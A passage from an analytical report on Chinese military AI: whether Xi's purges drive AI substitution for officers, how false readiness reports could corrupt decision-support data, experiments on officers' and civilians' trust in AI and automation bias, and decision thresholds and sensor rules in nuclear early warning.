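The researchers also left most requests about education and training for later papers. This matters because a government should buy different things to replace weak officers than to improve them. *China's AI Arsenal* says PLA officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields and model how competitors behave, the sort of tools a military buys to improve the officers it has.

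### Commanders' authority in *PLA Daily*

Lim tests the thesis against what the PLA tells its own members. He collected more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and used keywords to select about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. He then searched their full text for phrases such as "the commander decides" or "humans bear final responsibility". The number of articles that gave a human commander final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

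The newspaper was also writing far more about AI in general, so some increase was inevitable.

| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that mention AI or related subjects | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Those asserting the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Share | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

If the share had stayed the same, 2025 would have had about 117 such articles. Most of the increase therefore comes from greater interest in AI. A fairer comparison may be with articles that link AI to command, since a piece on automated warehouses has no reason to mention the commander's authority. Lim says the number of these articles roughly tripled, so the share among them has barely changed. *PLA Daily* has kept repeating the message as its enthusiasm for AI has grown, but not much more insistently than before.

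Lim acknowledges that the keyword method has limits. It measures how often a phrase appears, not what the article argues. For example, it might count a writer who mentions a "human in the loop" only to call the idea outdated, as one *PLA Daily* contributor did in 2020. Lim could estimate how often this happens by having people read a random sample of the 153.

Lim finds almost no support in the newspaper for using AI as a substitute for commanders. In articles defending commanders' role, he finds operational language about battlefields and the chain of command more than 20 times as often as language about party control. The usual argument is that someone must answer for decisions in war, not that commanders represent the party.

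*PLA Daily*'s silence is weak evidence against the idea that Xi wants machines because his generals might betray him, since the newspaper was never likely to print that. But it could easily have printed that AI should take over some decisions because officers lack skill. It had already printed hundreds of times that officers lack skill, and it hardly ever adds that AI should therefore decide for them. This is better evidence that the PLA has not adopted a policy of having AI take over officers' decisions. It doesn't rule out the milder idea of AI as a crutch for inexperienced commanders, because they would still have final authority.

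Lim still thinks substitution is probably happening. He argues that the purges reflect the leadership's distrust of commanders, that it hopes AI will compensate for them, and that it is imposing this on a military whose stated position is against it. The weak point in his argument is the distinction between the leadership and the military, because *PLA Daily* answers to Xi's own commission. If Xi wanted officers to accept a smaller role, he could have the newspaper prepare them for it. Lim would presumably reply that reassuring officers makes them easier to replace, but then almost anything the newspaper printed could fit his thesis.

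### How frightened officers could corrupt the AI

Lim's second argument is that substitution would fail even if Xi tried it. It runs as follows:

1. Purges make officers afraid to report bad news.
2. They exaggerate how well their units are trained and equipped.
3. Their reports go into the systems that support decisions, and into the data that developers use to train them.
4. The AI's advice is therefore wrong in the same direction as the reports.
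5. Leaders who bought the AI because they didn't trust their officers end up relying on those officers' claims.

*AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), published by FPRI, an American foreign policy institute, had already argued that Chinese intelligence officers are reluctant to give leaders unfiltered assessments. Lim adds to this by tracing the false information into AI systems.

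Suppose the PLA has 100 battalions, of which 60 are ready for war. The commanders of half the unready ones report that they are ready, so headquarters counts 80. A planning program will then wrongly approve an operation that needs 70, even though its arithmetic is correct. Testing may not reveal the problem, because the program will look accurate if testers compare its estimate of readiness with the same false reports. More data of this kind won't help either, because the errors all overstate readiness and so don't cancel out.

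There is some evidence for the early steps. Disciplinary regulations that the Central Military Commission issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim finds 50 to 70 *PLA Daily* articles a year that use terms for false or concealed reporting. But in the "problem shows" of 2015, officers exaggerated their faults because their superiors rewarded them for finding faults, which suggests that officers were shaping their reports to please superiors long before the latest purges. An AI trained on those reports would have been too pessimistic, so fear and ambition don't always distort the data in the same direction.

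It's also not obvious that purges increase lying, because they can frighten officers away from it too. Let *c* be the chance that inspectors catch a false report, *P* the punishment for lying and *H* the punishment for admitting that a unit isn't ready. An officer who cares only about his career will lie when

*c* × *P* < *H*

Suppose inspectors catch 20 percent of false reports, and an officer faces a punishment of 50 if he is caught lying and 15 if he reports honestly. His expected punishment for lying is 10, so he lies. If a purge doubles both punishments, he still lies, because the expected punishment for lying rises to 20 but the punishment for honesty rises to 30. If it doubles only the punishment for lying, he reports honestly, because 20 is more than 15. Lim's argument therefore holds only if the purges make honesty more dangerous relative to lying. They could well have done so if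 officers believe that Zhang and Liu fell because they told Xi that the PLA wasn't ready.

The inequality also suggests that the party could reduce false reporting by protecting officers who admit problems, as the 2019 guidance on honest mistakes tried to do, or by inspecting more often. In the original example, officers would stop lying once inspectors caught more than 30 percent of false reports.

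Lim says his argument applies mainly to systems that depend on human reports, such as those using readiness assessments, logistics data and personnel records. A program that looks for submarines in sonar recordings or tanks in satellite images doesn't depend on officers' reports about their own units. Many of the requests in the CSET study are for programs of this kind, and the systems for predicting world events would rely mainly on news, social media and commercial data. Frightened Chinese officers wouldn't distort that data, though an enemy could by flooding social media with false signals. The problem is likely to be worst in software that allocates forces and supplies, which is also the software a leader would most want if he doubted his commanders.

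Sensors might even help Xi catch dishonest officers. A commander can claim that all his vehicles work, but engine data might show that half of them haven't moved in months. Catching them this way would raise *c* in the inequality. Someone still has to install the sensors and leave them switched on, so Xi would still need to trust some people.

A human general would have the same problem with false reports as the AI, though he may know which subordinates exaggerate, and he can visit a unit to see for himself. Lim's argument shows that Xi will still have to trust people if he buys machines, but it doesn't show that machines are worse than generals.

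*PLA Daily* often discusses bad data. Lim counts about 340 articles that link AI to data quality or related problems, with the yearly number rising from 9 in 2018 to 77 in 2025. He searched with several combinations of terms and found no article that linked false reporting under political pressure to the data that military AI uses. He says this may mean only that nobody can publish such an argument, because it would blame Xi's campaign. PLA engineers may understand the problem, but they can't warn each other about it or debate a solution in the newspaper.

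### Delegating to officers instead

Some PLA researchers want to give officers more freedom. If distrust of officers is a reason to buy AI, it should also be a reason not to do this. *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command...* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study of Chinese military writing that RAND published the previous October. Chinese military writers expect new technology and much larger amounts of data to put growing demands on commanders. Some of them conclude that the PLA should adopt mission command, so that lower-ranking officers can decide quickly and keep going when headquarters can't reach them.

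The RAND researchers describe three possible outcomes:

- **Full adoption.** The leadership trusts its officers with more authority, and the PLA makes faster decisions and adapts better. This might also make China's leaders more willing to use force.
- **Stunted adoption.** Senior leaders support the idea but mid-level commanders don't trust their subordinates. Some units do well, while others exceed their authority and behave unpredictably in a crisis.
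- **Continued central control.** The party puts political control first, and the PLA's decisions remain slower and worse.

They expect adoption to be uneven and incomplete because it conflicts with the party's preference for central control. Even with full adoption, the division of authority between commanders and the party would slow decisions.

Blasko's evidence from 2018 shows the PLA taking small steps toward delegation. The army was trying to give brigade and battalion commanders more authority to operate independently. Navy officers debated whether to stop sending senior "instructor captains" to sea to guide a ship's captain, a practice critics called babysitting. One flotilla commander agreed that captains must learn to command alone but wanted to move carefully. This is not what one would expect from a leadership determined to take decisions away from officers, though it also has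 little reason to fear a coup by a battalion commander.

*The PLA and Mission Command* argues that Xi encourages new weapons and technology rather than creative thinking that might depart from party guidelines. It predicts that Chinese officers will therefore follow central orders and rely more on automated decision-making, which an enemy could disrupt or hack. If Xi refuses to delegate and wars become too fast for headquarters to manage by hand, machines could plausibly replace officers' judgment even if he never decides that machines are better.

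Distrust could also slow AI adoption. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, suggests that the PLA's centralized decision-making may make it harder to use decision support well. If a major has to wait for permission before acting, getting a recommendation in five seconds instead of an hour doesn't save him much time.

Mission command and AI are also compatible. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, from the U.S. Army War College, describes a Ukrainian officer, Shevchenko, who receives a single alert about an armored column and requests a strike without studying everything the sensors have collected. AI gives her enough information to act on her own initiative. If the PLA bought similar software for its captains, it would be both compensating for their inexperience and trusting them more.

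AI might move decisions up to senior commanders in other countries too. Air University's *Mission Command*, an American military reading list, describes a paper warning that once senior commanders can see everything their subordinates see, they may sacrifice mission command on the "altar of speed and efficiency". A Chinese general who used AI to give orders directly to a distant company might be acting out of distrust, or simply because the technology lets him.

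RAND calls bypassing intermediate units in this way "skip-echelon command" and expects more of it if mid-level commanders lack faith in their subordinates. The distrust would then come from inside the officer corps, not from Xi.

### Evidence that could settle the question

The purges did not hit every part of the PLA equally, so a researcher could compare branches. RTP reports that the missile force, the regional commands and the departments that develop equipment suffered most. If Xi wants AI to replace commanders he has removed, requests for command software should rise fastest in the branches that lost the most. Suppose they rose by 80 percent in the missile force and by 50 percent in a branch that the purges had mostly spared. The extra 30 points might be an effect of the purges or of something else about missiles, such as a greater need for speed, so the researcher would want to check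 whether requests had grown at similar rates in the two branches before the purges began. The purge of equipment officials also complicates the comparison, because a department whose managers have been imprisoned probably buys less of everything.

The CSET requests come from 2023 and 2024, so the fall of Zhang and Liu in 2026 can't have caused them. Requests from 2026 and 2027 would be a much better test.

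Researchers could also apply the same search and categories to American requests. If command software made up a similar share of both countries' AI purchases, there would be little difference for distrust to explain. Distrust would be one possible reason for a much higher Chinese share, as would the PLA's lack of combat experience.

Spending on officers and their training would help distinguish between the two versions of the thesis. A military that uses AI to improve its officers would probably keep paying for exercises, staff courses and simulators, and teach officers when to reject the software's advice. A military that has given up on its officers would probably let training shrink as it adopts the software, or assign fewer staff officers to a headquarters.

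The most revealing detail would still be how freely officers can reject the machine's advice. Most developers would want to record rejections to improve the software. But a system that sent each rejection to the officer's political commissar, or counted it against him at his next promotion, would be much harder to explain as ordinary modernization. Suppose the chance of finding such a requirement is 30 percent if distrust is the main motive and 5 percent if it isn't. Finding one should then raise a 40 percent belief in the thesis to 80 percent. Failing to find one in the PLA's public requests would not prove much, because the PLA would have good reason to leave it out.

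## How far soldiers and citizens trust AI in surveys and experiments

An officer who is free to reject a machine's advice may still always follow it or always ignore it. Researchers have run experiments on how American officers and cadets, and civilians in several countries including China, treat AI. None of the experiments described here tested members of the PLA, so at best they are good evidence about the American military only.

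### Officers who support AI they don't trust

Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, ran two experiments in October 2023 on officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges. The military draws its future generals and admirals from these students. Many had deployed to combat and made decisions about drones.

In the first experiment, reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) randomly assigned officers to five groups. Four groups each read about an AI technology that helped with either tactical decisions on the battlefield or strategic decisions about the whole war, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth read a version without these details. All the officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five.

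Officers had the least trust in AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight. Their trust was 18.8 percent lower than in the fifth group. With human oversight it was 10.5 percent lower, so human oversight reduced the difference by less than half.

For tactical decisions, however, the officers gave the most support to AI under machine oversight, which Lushenko calls "minotaur warfare". In this arrangement, a machine might direct a patrol of soldiers. The officers supported minotaur warfare significantly more than they trusted it.

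In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military*, with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko says he thinks senior officers have learned to support technology they don't trust because their superiors keep describing it as game-changing. Fear of falling behind a rival could also lead an officer to report more support for a technology than trust in it.

This finding is slightly at odds with the American account. American officers said they would support letting machines run tactical operations. Robert Work expected authoritarian regimes to do this, and Chinese officials accuse the United States of doing it. The finding is also consistent with the view that soldiers may adopt AI despite doubting it. However, the officers were only rating a paragraph on a five-point scale, which did not commit them to acting on their answers.

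### What makes officers trust a system

The second experiment looked at which features of a system matter. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a conjoint design, which works like this:

1. An officer reads about a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against an enemy of similar strength.
2. The description combines nine features at random, including the system's purpose, its precision, how much control humans have, how many civilians die, who regulates it and which other country has it.
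3. The officer rates the system from strong distrust to strong trust, and then does the same for eight more descriptions.
4. Lushenko averages all the ratings of systems that share a feature, such as maximum precision, and compares them with the ratings of the rest. Because the other features vary at random, they should roughly cancel out.

In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reports more than 800 ratings from nearly 100 officers who gave usable answers. The officers were not a representative sample of the American military, but they answered consistently. When Lushenko repeated a description, the two ratings agreed 87 percent of the time.

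He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), on which 0.5 is neutral.

| Feature | Version | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Moderate | 0.59 |
| | Substantial | 0.62 |
| | Maximum | 0.70 |
| Control | Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| | Shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Purpose | Protecting forces | 0.66 |
| | Collecting intelligence | 0.68 |
| Regulation | American | 0.66 |
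| | International | 0.67 |
| Civilian deaths | Highest number | 0.47 |

The officers preferred shared control to both full autonomy and manual operation. They were especially wary of fully autonomous strike systems. One officer wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. That officer was willing to trade some accountability for accuracy, which is inconsistent with the responsibility argument in *PLA Daily*.

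International regulation increased officers' trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation, a result Lushenko emphasizes. But American regulation increased it almost as much, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The officers seem to have wanted some regulation without caring much whose it was.

He also concludes that the officers were skeptical of AI. That seems too strong, since even fully autonomous systems averaged above 0.5. Of the versions in the table, only the one that killed the most civilians averaged below 0.5.

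Lushenko defines trust as the expectation that a technology will reliably do what it should, but some officers were probably rating whether they approved of using it. The highest number of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31, while maximum precision raised it by only 0.11. A reliable system can still kill civilians, as when a missile hits exactly the building its operator chose and kills everyone next door. Other officers may have taken civilian deaths as a sign of a faulty system.

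The 2026 article presents these results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war. But the officers read about a technology that the Army used for tasks such as strikes and collecting intelligence, and in 2024 Lushenko had described the same results as being about trust in AI on the battlefield. He argues that officers apply similar considerations at every level of war, and suggests that anyone who disagrees repeat the experiment with explicitly strategic scenarios. Officers in his own first experiment reacted differently to tactical and strategic AI, which is a reason to disagree. The second experiment is therefore much better evidence about weapons and sensors than about software that advises a president.

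Telling officers that China or Russia had also adopted a technology did not change their trust in it. A few said the rival's adoption made them less confident, and one explained that China might have developed countermeasures. In the first experiment, officers who feared falling behind other countries did report more trust, but Lushenko measured that fear instead of assigning it at random, so enthusiasm for AI could explain both the fear and the trust. An arms race may push officers to accept AI without making them think it works better.

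### Younger soldiers

In November 2023 Lushenko gave his second experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the older officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed a lot to the mission.

In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and Robert Sparrow examine the common assumption that young soldiers will trust AI because they grew up with computers. Sparrow, a philosopher, warns in the podcast against deferring to these "digital natives". Someone who has used a technology all their life may understand it better, or may have stopped noticing its faults.

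Experience of combat might matter as much as age. Lushenko cites a 2017 article by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who found that troops preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed this. The Reserve Officers' Training Corps cadets and the officers were both imagining a war, but fewer of the cadets would have experienced a real one.

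All these studies asked people how much they trusted a machine. Researchers can only find out whether people follow a machine when it is wrong by having it give them some wrong advice.

### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. Roughly 1,000 people took part in each of nine countries: the United States, China, Russia, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The Chinese and Russian samples included only people in cities.

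Participants began with five untimed practice rounds, with feedback on whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After answering, they usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", who had either completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it. The recommendations were right about half the time.

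Horowitz and Kahn used the same wording for the human and machine advisers, and there was no actual algorithm, so any difference in how people responded came from their beliefs about humans and machines.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. They changed more often for a human adviser than for an AI when the adviser was fully trained, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect a half-trained human to make more mistakes than a half-trained algorithm. People who had done well in practice relied less on advice. Those with a perfect practice score changed their answers about 18 percent of the time after hearing from the AI, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got everything wrong.

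Horowitz and Kahn's main finding concerns people's background in AI, which they measured by participants' familiarity with AI, knowledge of it, and experience with it or with programming. They then estimated how likely people at each level of background were to change their answer when the AI advised them.

| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
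| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this curve to mean that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, while those who know a little become overconfident and rely on it too much. In their view, people who know a lot have learned its limits and rely on it about the right amount.

The left side of the curve fits this story better than the right. On the combined measure, experts changed their answers 16 percent of the time and novices 20 percent. If the novices' rate is a sign of aversion, the experts' lower rate looks like more aversion, not good judgment. The story is better supported by how well the experts used the advice. Among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. However, only 25 participants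 answered both knowledge questions completely correctly, so there were few real experts to study.

Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for country, which makes it less likely that the curve merely reflects differences between countries. But they did not report those differences, so the experiment does not show whether Chinese people rely on AI more than Americans do.

The survey is also from 2022, before current AI systems, although the article came out in a journal in 2024. The imaginary algorithm's accuracy is fixed, but people's ideas about algorithms may have changed since then. Someone who counted as highly familiar with AI in 2022 might be average now, and nobody knows whether the peak of the curve has moved.

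### What the West Point study shows about training

Horowitz and Kahn assumed that soldiers would do this task much as civilians do. Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption in May 2025 by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) covers the same study, though it calls the adviser a chatbot.

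| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first row understates how often people followed bad advice, because it includes the rounds in which the AI was right. The second row excludes those rounds and adjusts for age, sex, background in AI, attitudes to AI and performance in practice. On either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to show automation bias.

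The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested an adviser was. They changed their answers almost twice as often for one that had completed its training as for one that had not, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. The cadets were more excited about AI than the civilians and saw more benefits in it, but they also worried more about its dangers and had more doubts about its accuracy. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while many more civilians agreed than disagreed.

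It is tempting to conclude that West Point's training halves automation bias, and the headline in Defense One more or less does. The study can't show this, because every cadet had received the training and there was no untrained group of cadets to compare them with. The two groups differed in many other ways:

- The cadets were all at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.
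- The cadets took the test three years later, after AI tools had become much more common.
- About 72 percent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 percent of the civilians.
- The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, and the civilians only 52 percent.

Kahn and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences, but not for the kind of person who applies to West Point or for how hard people tried. Their results also make it less likely that knowing about AI protected the cadets. Once they had separated cadets from civilians, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed bad advice. West Point's training in making decisions might still have helped. To find out, researchers could train a randomly chosen half of a class first and test everyone before the other half began.

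Even if the training works, most soldiers don't receive it. Horowitz, who worked on the study, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### A problem with the aversion figures

The way Kahn and colleagues counted probably explains two apparent results in the third row of the table: cadets and civilians were equally prone to algorithm aversion, and both were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

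Each of the 236 cadets completed five easy rounds, and the experiment was designed to provide AI advice in four-ninths of these rounds on average, or about 524. The comparison covers 516 rounds, so it appears to include almost every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the AI recommended the answer the cadet had already given.

Kahn and colleagues count someone as following advice only if they change their answer to match it. Suppose a cadet correctly identifies an enemy aircraft, the algorithm agrees, and she keeps her answer. Under this definition, she has rejected correct advice and counts as averse to algorithms.

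The size of the figures supports the same conclusion. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so the highest possible score on this measure is about 50 percent. Both groups scored close to that, presumably because many people's first answers were right. The true rate of aversion could be much lower, and it could differ between cadets and civilians. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

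The finding on automation bias is more reliable. People can be misled into a wrong answer only if they start with the right one. Judging by the practice rounds, the cadets started with the right answer more often, so they had more chances to be misled, yet they were misled less.

There is decent evidence that these cadets resist bad advice from a machine, but not that they take good advice. An army needs officers who do both, because one who ignored every recommendation would never show automation bias but would get nothing from the software.

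### Chinese and American civilians

Polls consistently find that the Chinese public trusts AI more than the American public does. In a five-country poll by the public relations firm Edelman (2025), 54 percent of people in China said they embraced the growing use of AI, compared with 17 percent in the United States. In the same poll, 87 percent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, a higher share than in November 2023 (Telum Media, *AI trust higher among Chinese public than in the West*, 2025). An earlier Edelman survey found that 72 percent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States (Axios, *Trust in AI is much higher in China than in the U.S.*).

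Much of this difference may have little to do with AI. Edelman (2026) also publishes an index of how much people trust business, government, the media and nongovernmental organizations. China scored 80 and the United States 47, a gap of 33 points, compared with 40 points for AI in the survey that Axios covered. The two gaps are only roughly comparable because the questions and samples differ, but people who say they trust almost everything will usually say they trust AI too. Some Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes.

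Americans' doubts may partly be about who controls AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 41 percent of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, while 27 percent thought it would go too far. Someone who worries that regulation will be too weak could think AI works well and still not trust the companies selling it.

Trusting AI in general is also different from wanting it to choose targets. In a 2018 Ipsos poll, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 32 percent of Chinese respondents supported using lethal autonomous weapons in war and 60 percent opposed it, compared with 24 percent and 52 percent of Americans. Both figures were higher in China because fewer respondents there were undecided. The poll is too old to show what either public thinks now.

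Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a newer experiment on whether people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China care about a weapon's mistakes. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues told some participants about targeting risks before asking whether they supported autonomous weapons. People in all four countries responded to this information in similar ways. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. The similarity across countries suggests that Chinese civilians do not simply have faith in machines, since such faith should have made them less responsive than Americans to warnings about errors.

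### Why civilian attitudes say little about officers

A person answering an Edelman poll may be thinking of a chatbot or a translation app, where the user can usually try again after a mistake. An officer using AI to find targets may not have that chance, and may have to explain the mistake to a court.

Militaries also select and train their members, which may be why the West Point cadets were far less likely to follow bad advice than civilians of the same age. The difference is large enough that guessing how PLA officers behave from polls of Chinese civilians would be unwise.

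Most Chinese poll respondents said they trusted AI, but PLA-linked writers in the military and defense industry complained that it was opaque, easy to deceive and short of realistic data. These writers may be no more typical of PLA officers than the poll respondents are, but they were at least writing about military systems.

Even a perfect survey of Chinese officers' trust in AI would not measure how much the PLA relies on AI, because soldiers don't always choose which tools they use.

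Civilian attitudes have some relevance because armies recruit from the public. If young Chinese people use AI more than young Americans do, PLA recruits may start with more experience of it than American recruits. That could make them more or less prone to automation bias, depending on which side of the peak they are on in Horowitz and Kahn's curve.

### An experiment on PLA officers

Lushenko writes that researchers lack evidence on how culture affects soldiers' trust in AI. He cites a study that found senior British officers weigh much the same things as American ones, but Britain is a close American ally whose officers often work with Americans. The closest these experiments come to studying Chinese officers is Horowitz and Kahn's sample of about 1,000 Chinese city dwellers, for whom they published no separate results. So the experiments don't show whether Chinese officers trust machines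 more or less than American officers do.

A fairly small study could compare PLA and West Point cadets directly. Suppose both groups did the aircraft task, and one followed wrong advice 8 percent of the time and the other 18 percent, about the same gap as between the cadets and civilians. Researchers would have a good chance of detecting that difference with roughly 175 rounds of wrong advice on each side, or about 160 cadets if they kept the original design. Getting permission to test Chinese cadets and publish the results would be the hard part.

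A second version could test whether distrust of officers shapes how the PLA uses AI. Researchers could tell a random half of the cadets that their superiors would see every AI recommendation the cadets rejected. If Chinese cadets followed more bad advice than Americans only when told this, the cause would be fear of their superiors, not trust in the machine.

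## Which errors and accidents each side is willing to risk

In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy counted the same as mistaking an enemy for a friend. In war, the first mistake may kill an ally and the second may let a bomber through. Setting a system to label aircraft as hostile more readily usually means it misses fewer enemies but misidentifies more friends. A military therefore has to choose which mistake it would rather risk, and the choice depends partly on what it believes about its people and machines.

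### When to act on a warning

Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a real attack. Acting is a mistake if the threat isn't real, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Waiting is a mistake if the threat is real, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Acting is better when (1 − *p*) × *F* is less than *p* × *M*, which is the same as

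*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the threshold for action. In an example with invented costs, both sides receive the same warning and agree that it has a 30 percent chance of being real.

| | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Response to a 30% warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side A | 9 | 1 | 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9 | Ignores it |
| Side B | 1 | 9 | 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1 | Acts on it |

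The two sides trust their machines equally, but B is more afraid of missing an attack.

Trust in the machine affects *p*, the estimated probability that a warning is real. If B's commanders thought their sensors were poor, they might put *p* at only 5 percent for the same warning, and wait. So a country can be too quick to act either because it trusts its machines too much or because it gives too much weight to the harm of missing a real attack. Better testing would help with the first problem but do little about the second, for which the country would need forces that could survive a surprise attack.

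A leader's beliefs about his officers affect how much harm he expects from a missed attack or a false alarm. If he thinks they cope badly with the unexpected, as the PLA's "five incapables" slogan suggests, he will expect a surprise attack to do more damage, which lowers his threshold for acting on a warning. If he also thinks they would overreact to a false alarm, that raises the threshold again.

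A military can respond to a warning without shooting. Waking a general does little harm if the alarm is false, so a 1 percent chance of a real attack might be enough to justify it. Launching nuclear weapons by mistake would start a nuclear war, so that should require an extremely high probability. A fear of missed attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the warning would trigger.

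### Whether Chinese experts fear missed attacks more

The best-known evidence that the two sides worry about different errors comes from Lora Saalman, a specialist on AI and nuclear weapons. Her *Fear of False Negatives* (2018) describes a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language writings on AI and autonomy. A false negative is a real attack that the system misses, and a false positive is a false alarm. According to Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (2026), Saalman found that the Chinese authors, unlike American military analysts, mainly looked for ways to reduce false negatives.

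This is weaker evidence about nuclear strategy than it sounds. Some of the Chinese writers worked at an academy of armored forces engineering or a fiber optics laboratory, and Saalman wrote that most of the research concerned modest improvements to existing equipment. An engineer working on a tank's sensors is supposed to help the tank find more targets. The comparison also matches Chinese technical writers with American military analysts, who have different jobs. Comparing radar engineers in both countries would be fairer.

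Some of the Chinese research on early warning is about air defense rather than nuclear retaliation. Richter and Tom find that PLA writers who discuss detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft usually want to shoot them down. A false alarm might then waste an interceptor or, at worst, destroy an airliner, but it wouldn't launch a nuclear missile.

The evidence about the nuclear forces is more direct. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to support an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would launch its missiles before the enemy's first warheads exploded. Under this policy, a faulty sensor can cause a country to start a nuclear war, a risk it would avoid by waiting for an explosion before retaliating. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA textbook, stresses rapid response and high alert for land-based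 missiles but, according to Richter and Tom, barely mentions false alarms. They also report that a research director in the PLA's Rocket Force received praise in 2025 for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

American writers on AI often begin by discussing a false alarm. Kania (2018) opens *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* with the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and points out that an officer in Stanislav Petrov's place who simply trusted the system could have started a nuclear war.

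### One sensor or two

The American military guards against false alarms with a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm that ballistic missiles are coming before the United States retaliates. The sensors are mainly satellites that detect a rocket's heat and radars that track it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the second sensor matters so much. Suppose that during a crisis there is a 1 in 500 chance that an attack is under way. The satellites and the radars each detect 99 percent of real attacks, and each raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time. If the satellites raise the alarm before the radars have had time to look, the chance that the attack is real is

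0.002 × 0.99 / (0.002 × 0.99 + 0.998 × 0.01) ≈ 17 percent

If the radars then raise the alarm too, the chance rises to about 95 percent. Side A, with its threshold of 0.9, would wait for the radars, while side B would act on the satellites alone. But A loses time by waiting, and it will miss about 2 percent of attacks instead of 1 percent, because either sensor might fail to detect one.

Richter and Tom think China has the satellites and radars for such a rule but probably doesn't have the rule. PLA researchers, including some linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang, want to merge data from different sensors, often using machine learning, to produce a single verdict. A merged system is less affected by an error in any one sensor, keeps working if one fails, and saves time.

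In principle, a merged system could reach the same 95 percent from the same two alarms, but the calculation assumes that the satellites and the radars make mistakes independently. If a fault in the shared program caused both alarms, the second adds no information and the true figure is still 17 percent. An officer who sees only the combined score can't tell whether this has happened.

Some Chinese analysts expect AI to make false alarms less likely. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites an academic at Dalian Maritime University who argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgments. She also describes a 2018 Tsinghua report which held that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when countries can't guess each other's intentions. By contrast, SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches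 to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that greater reliance on AI may bring both false positives and false negatives. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI could give leaders false confidence in what they think they know. These writers disagree about how accurate *p* will be once AI helps to estimate it, but they could still agree about how high the threshold should be.

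Richter and Tom admit that merging data doesn't prove China lacks a two-sensor rule, and that the subject is too secret for high confidence. They would count it as evidence of such a rule if China used separate AI assessments for each type of sensor, if it used merged results only as advice, or if its leaders discussed false alarms more.

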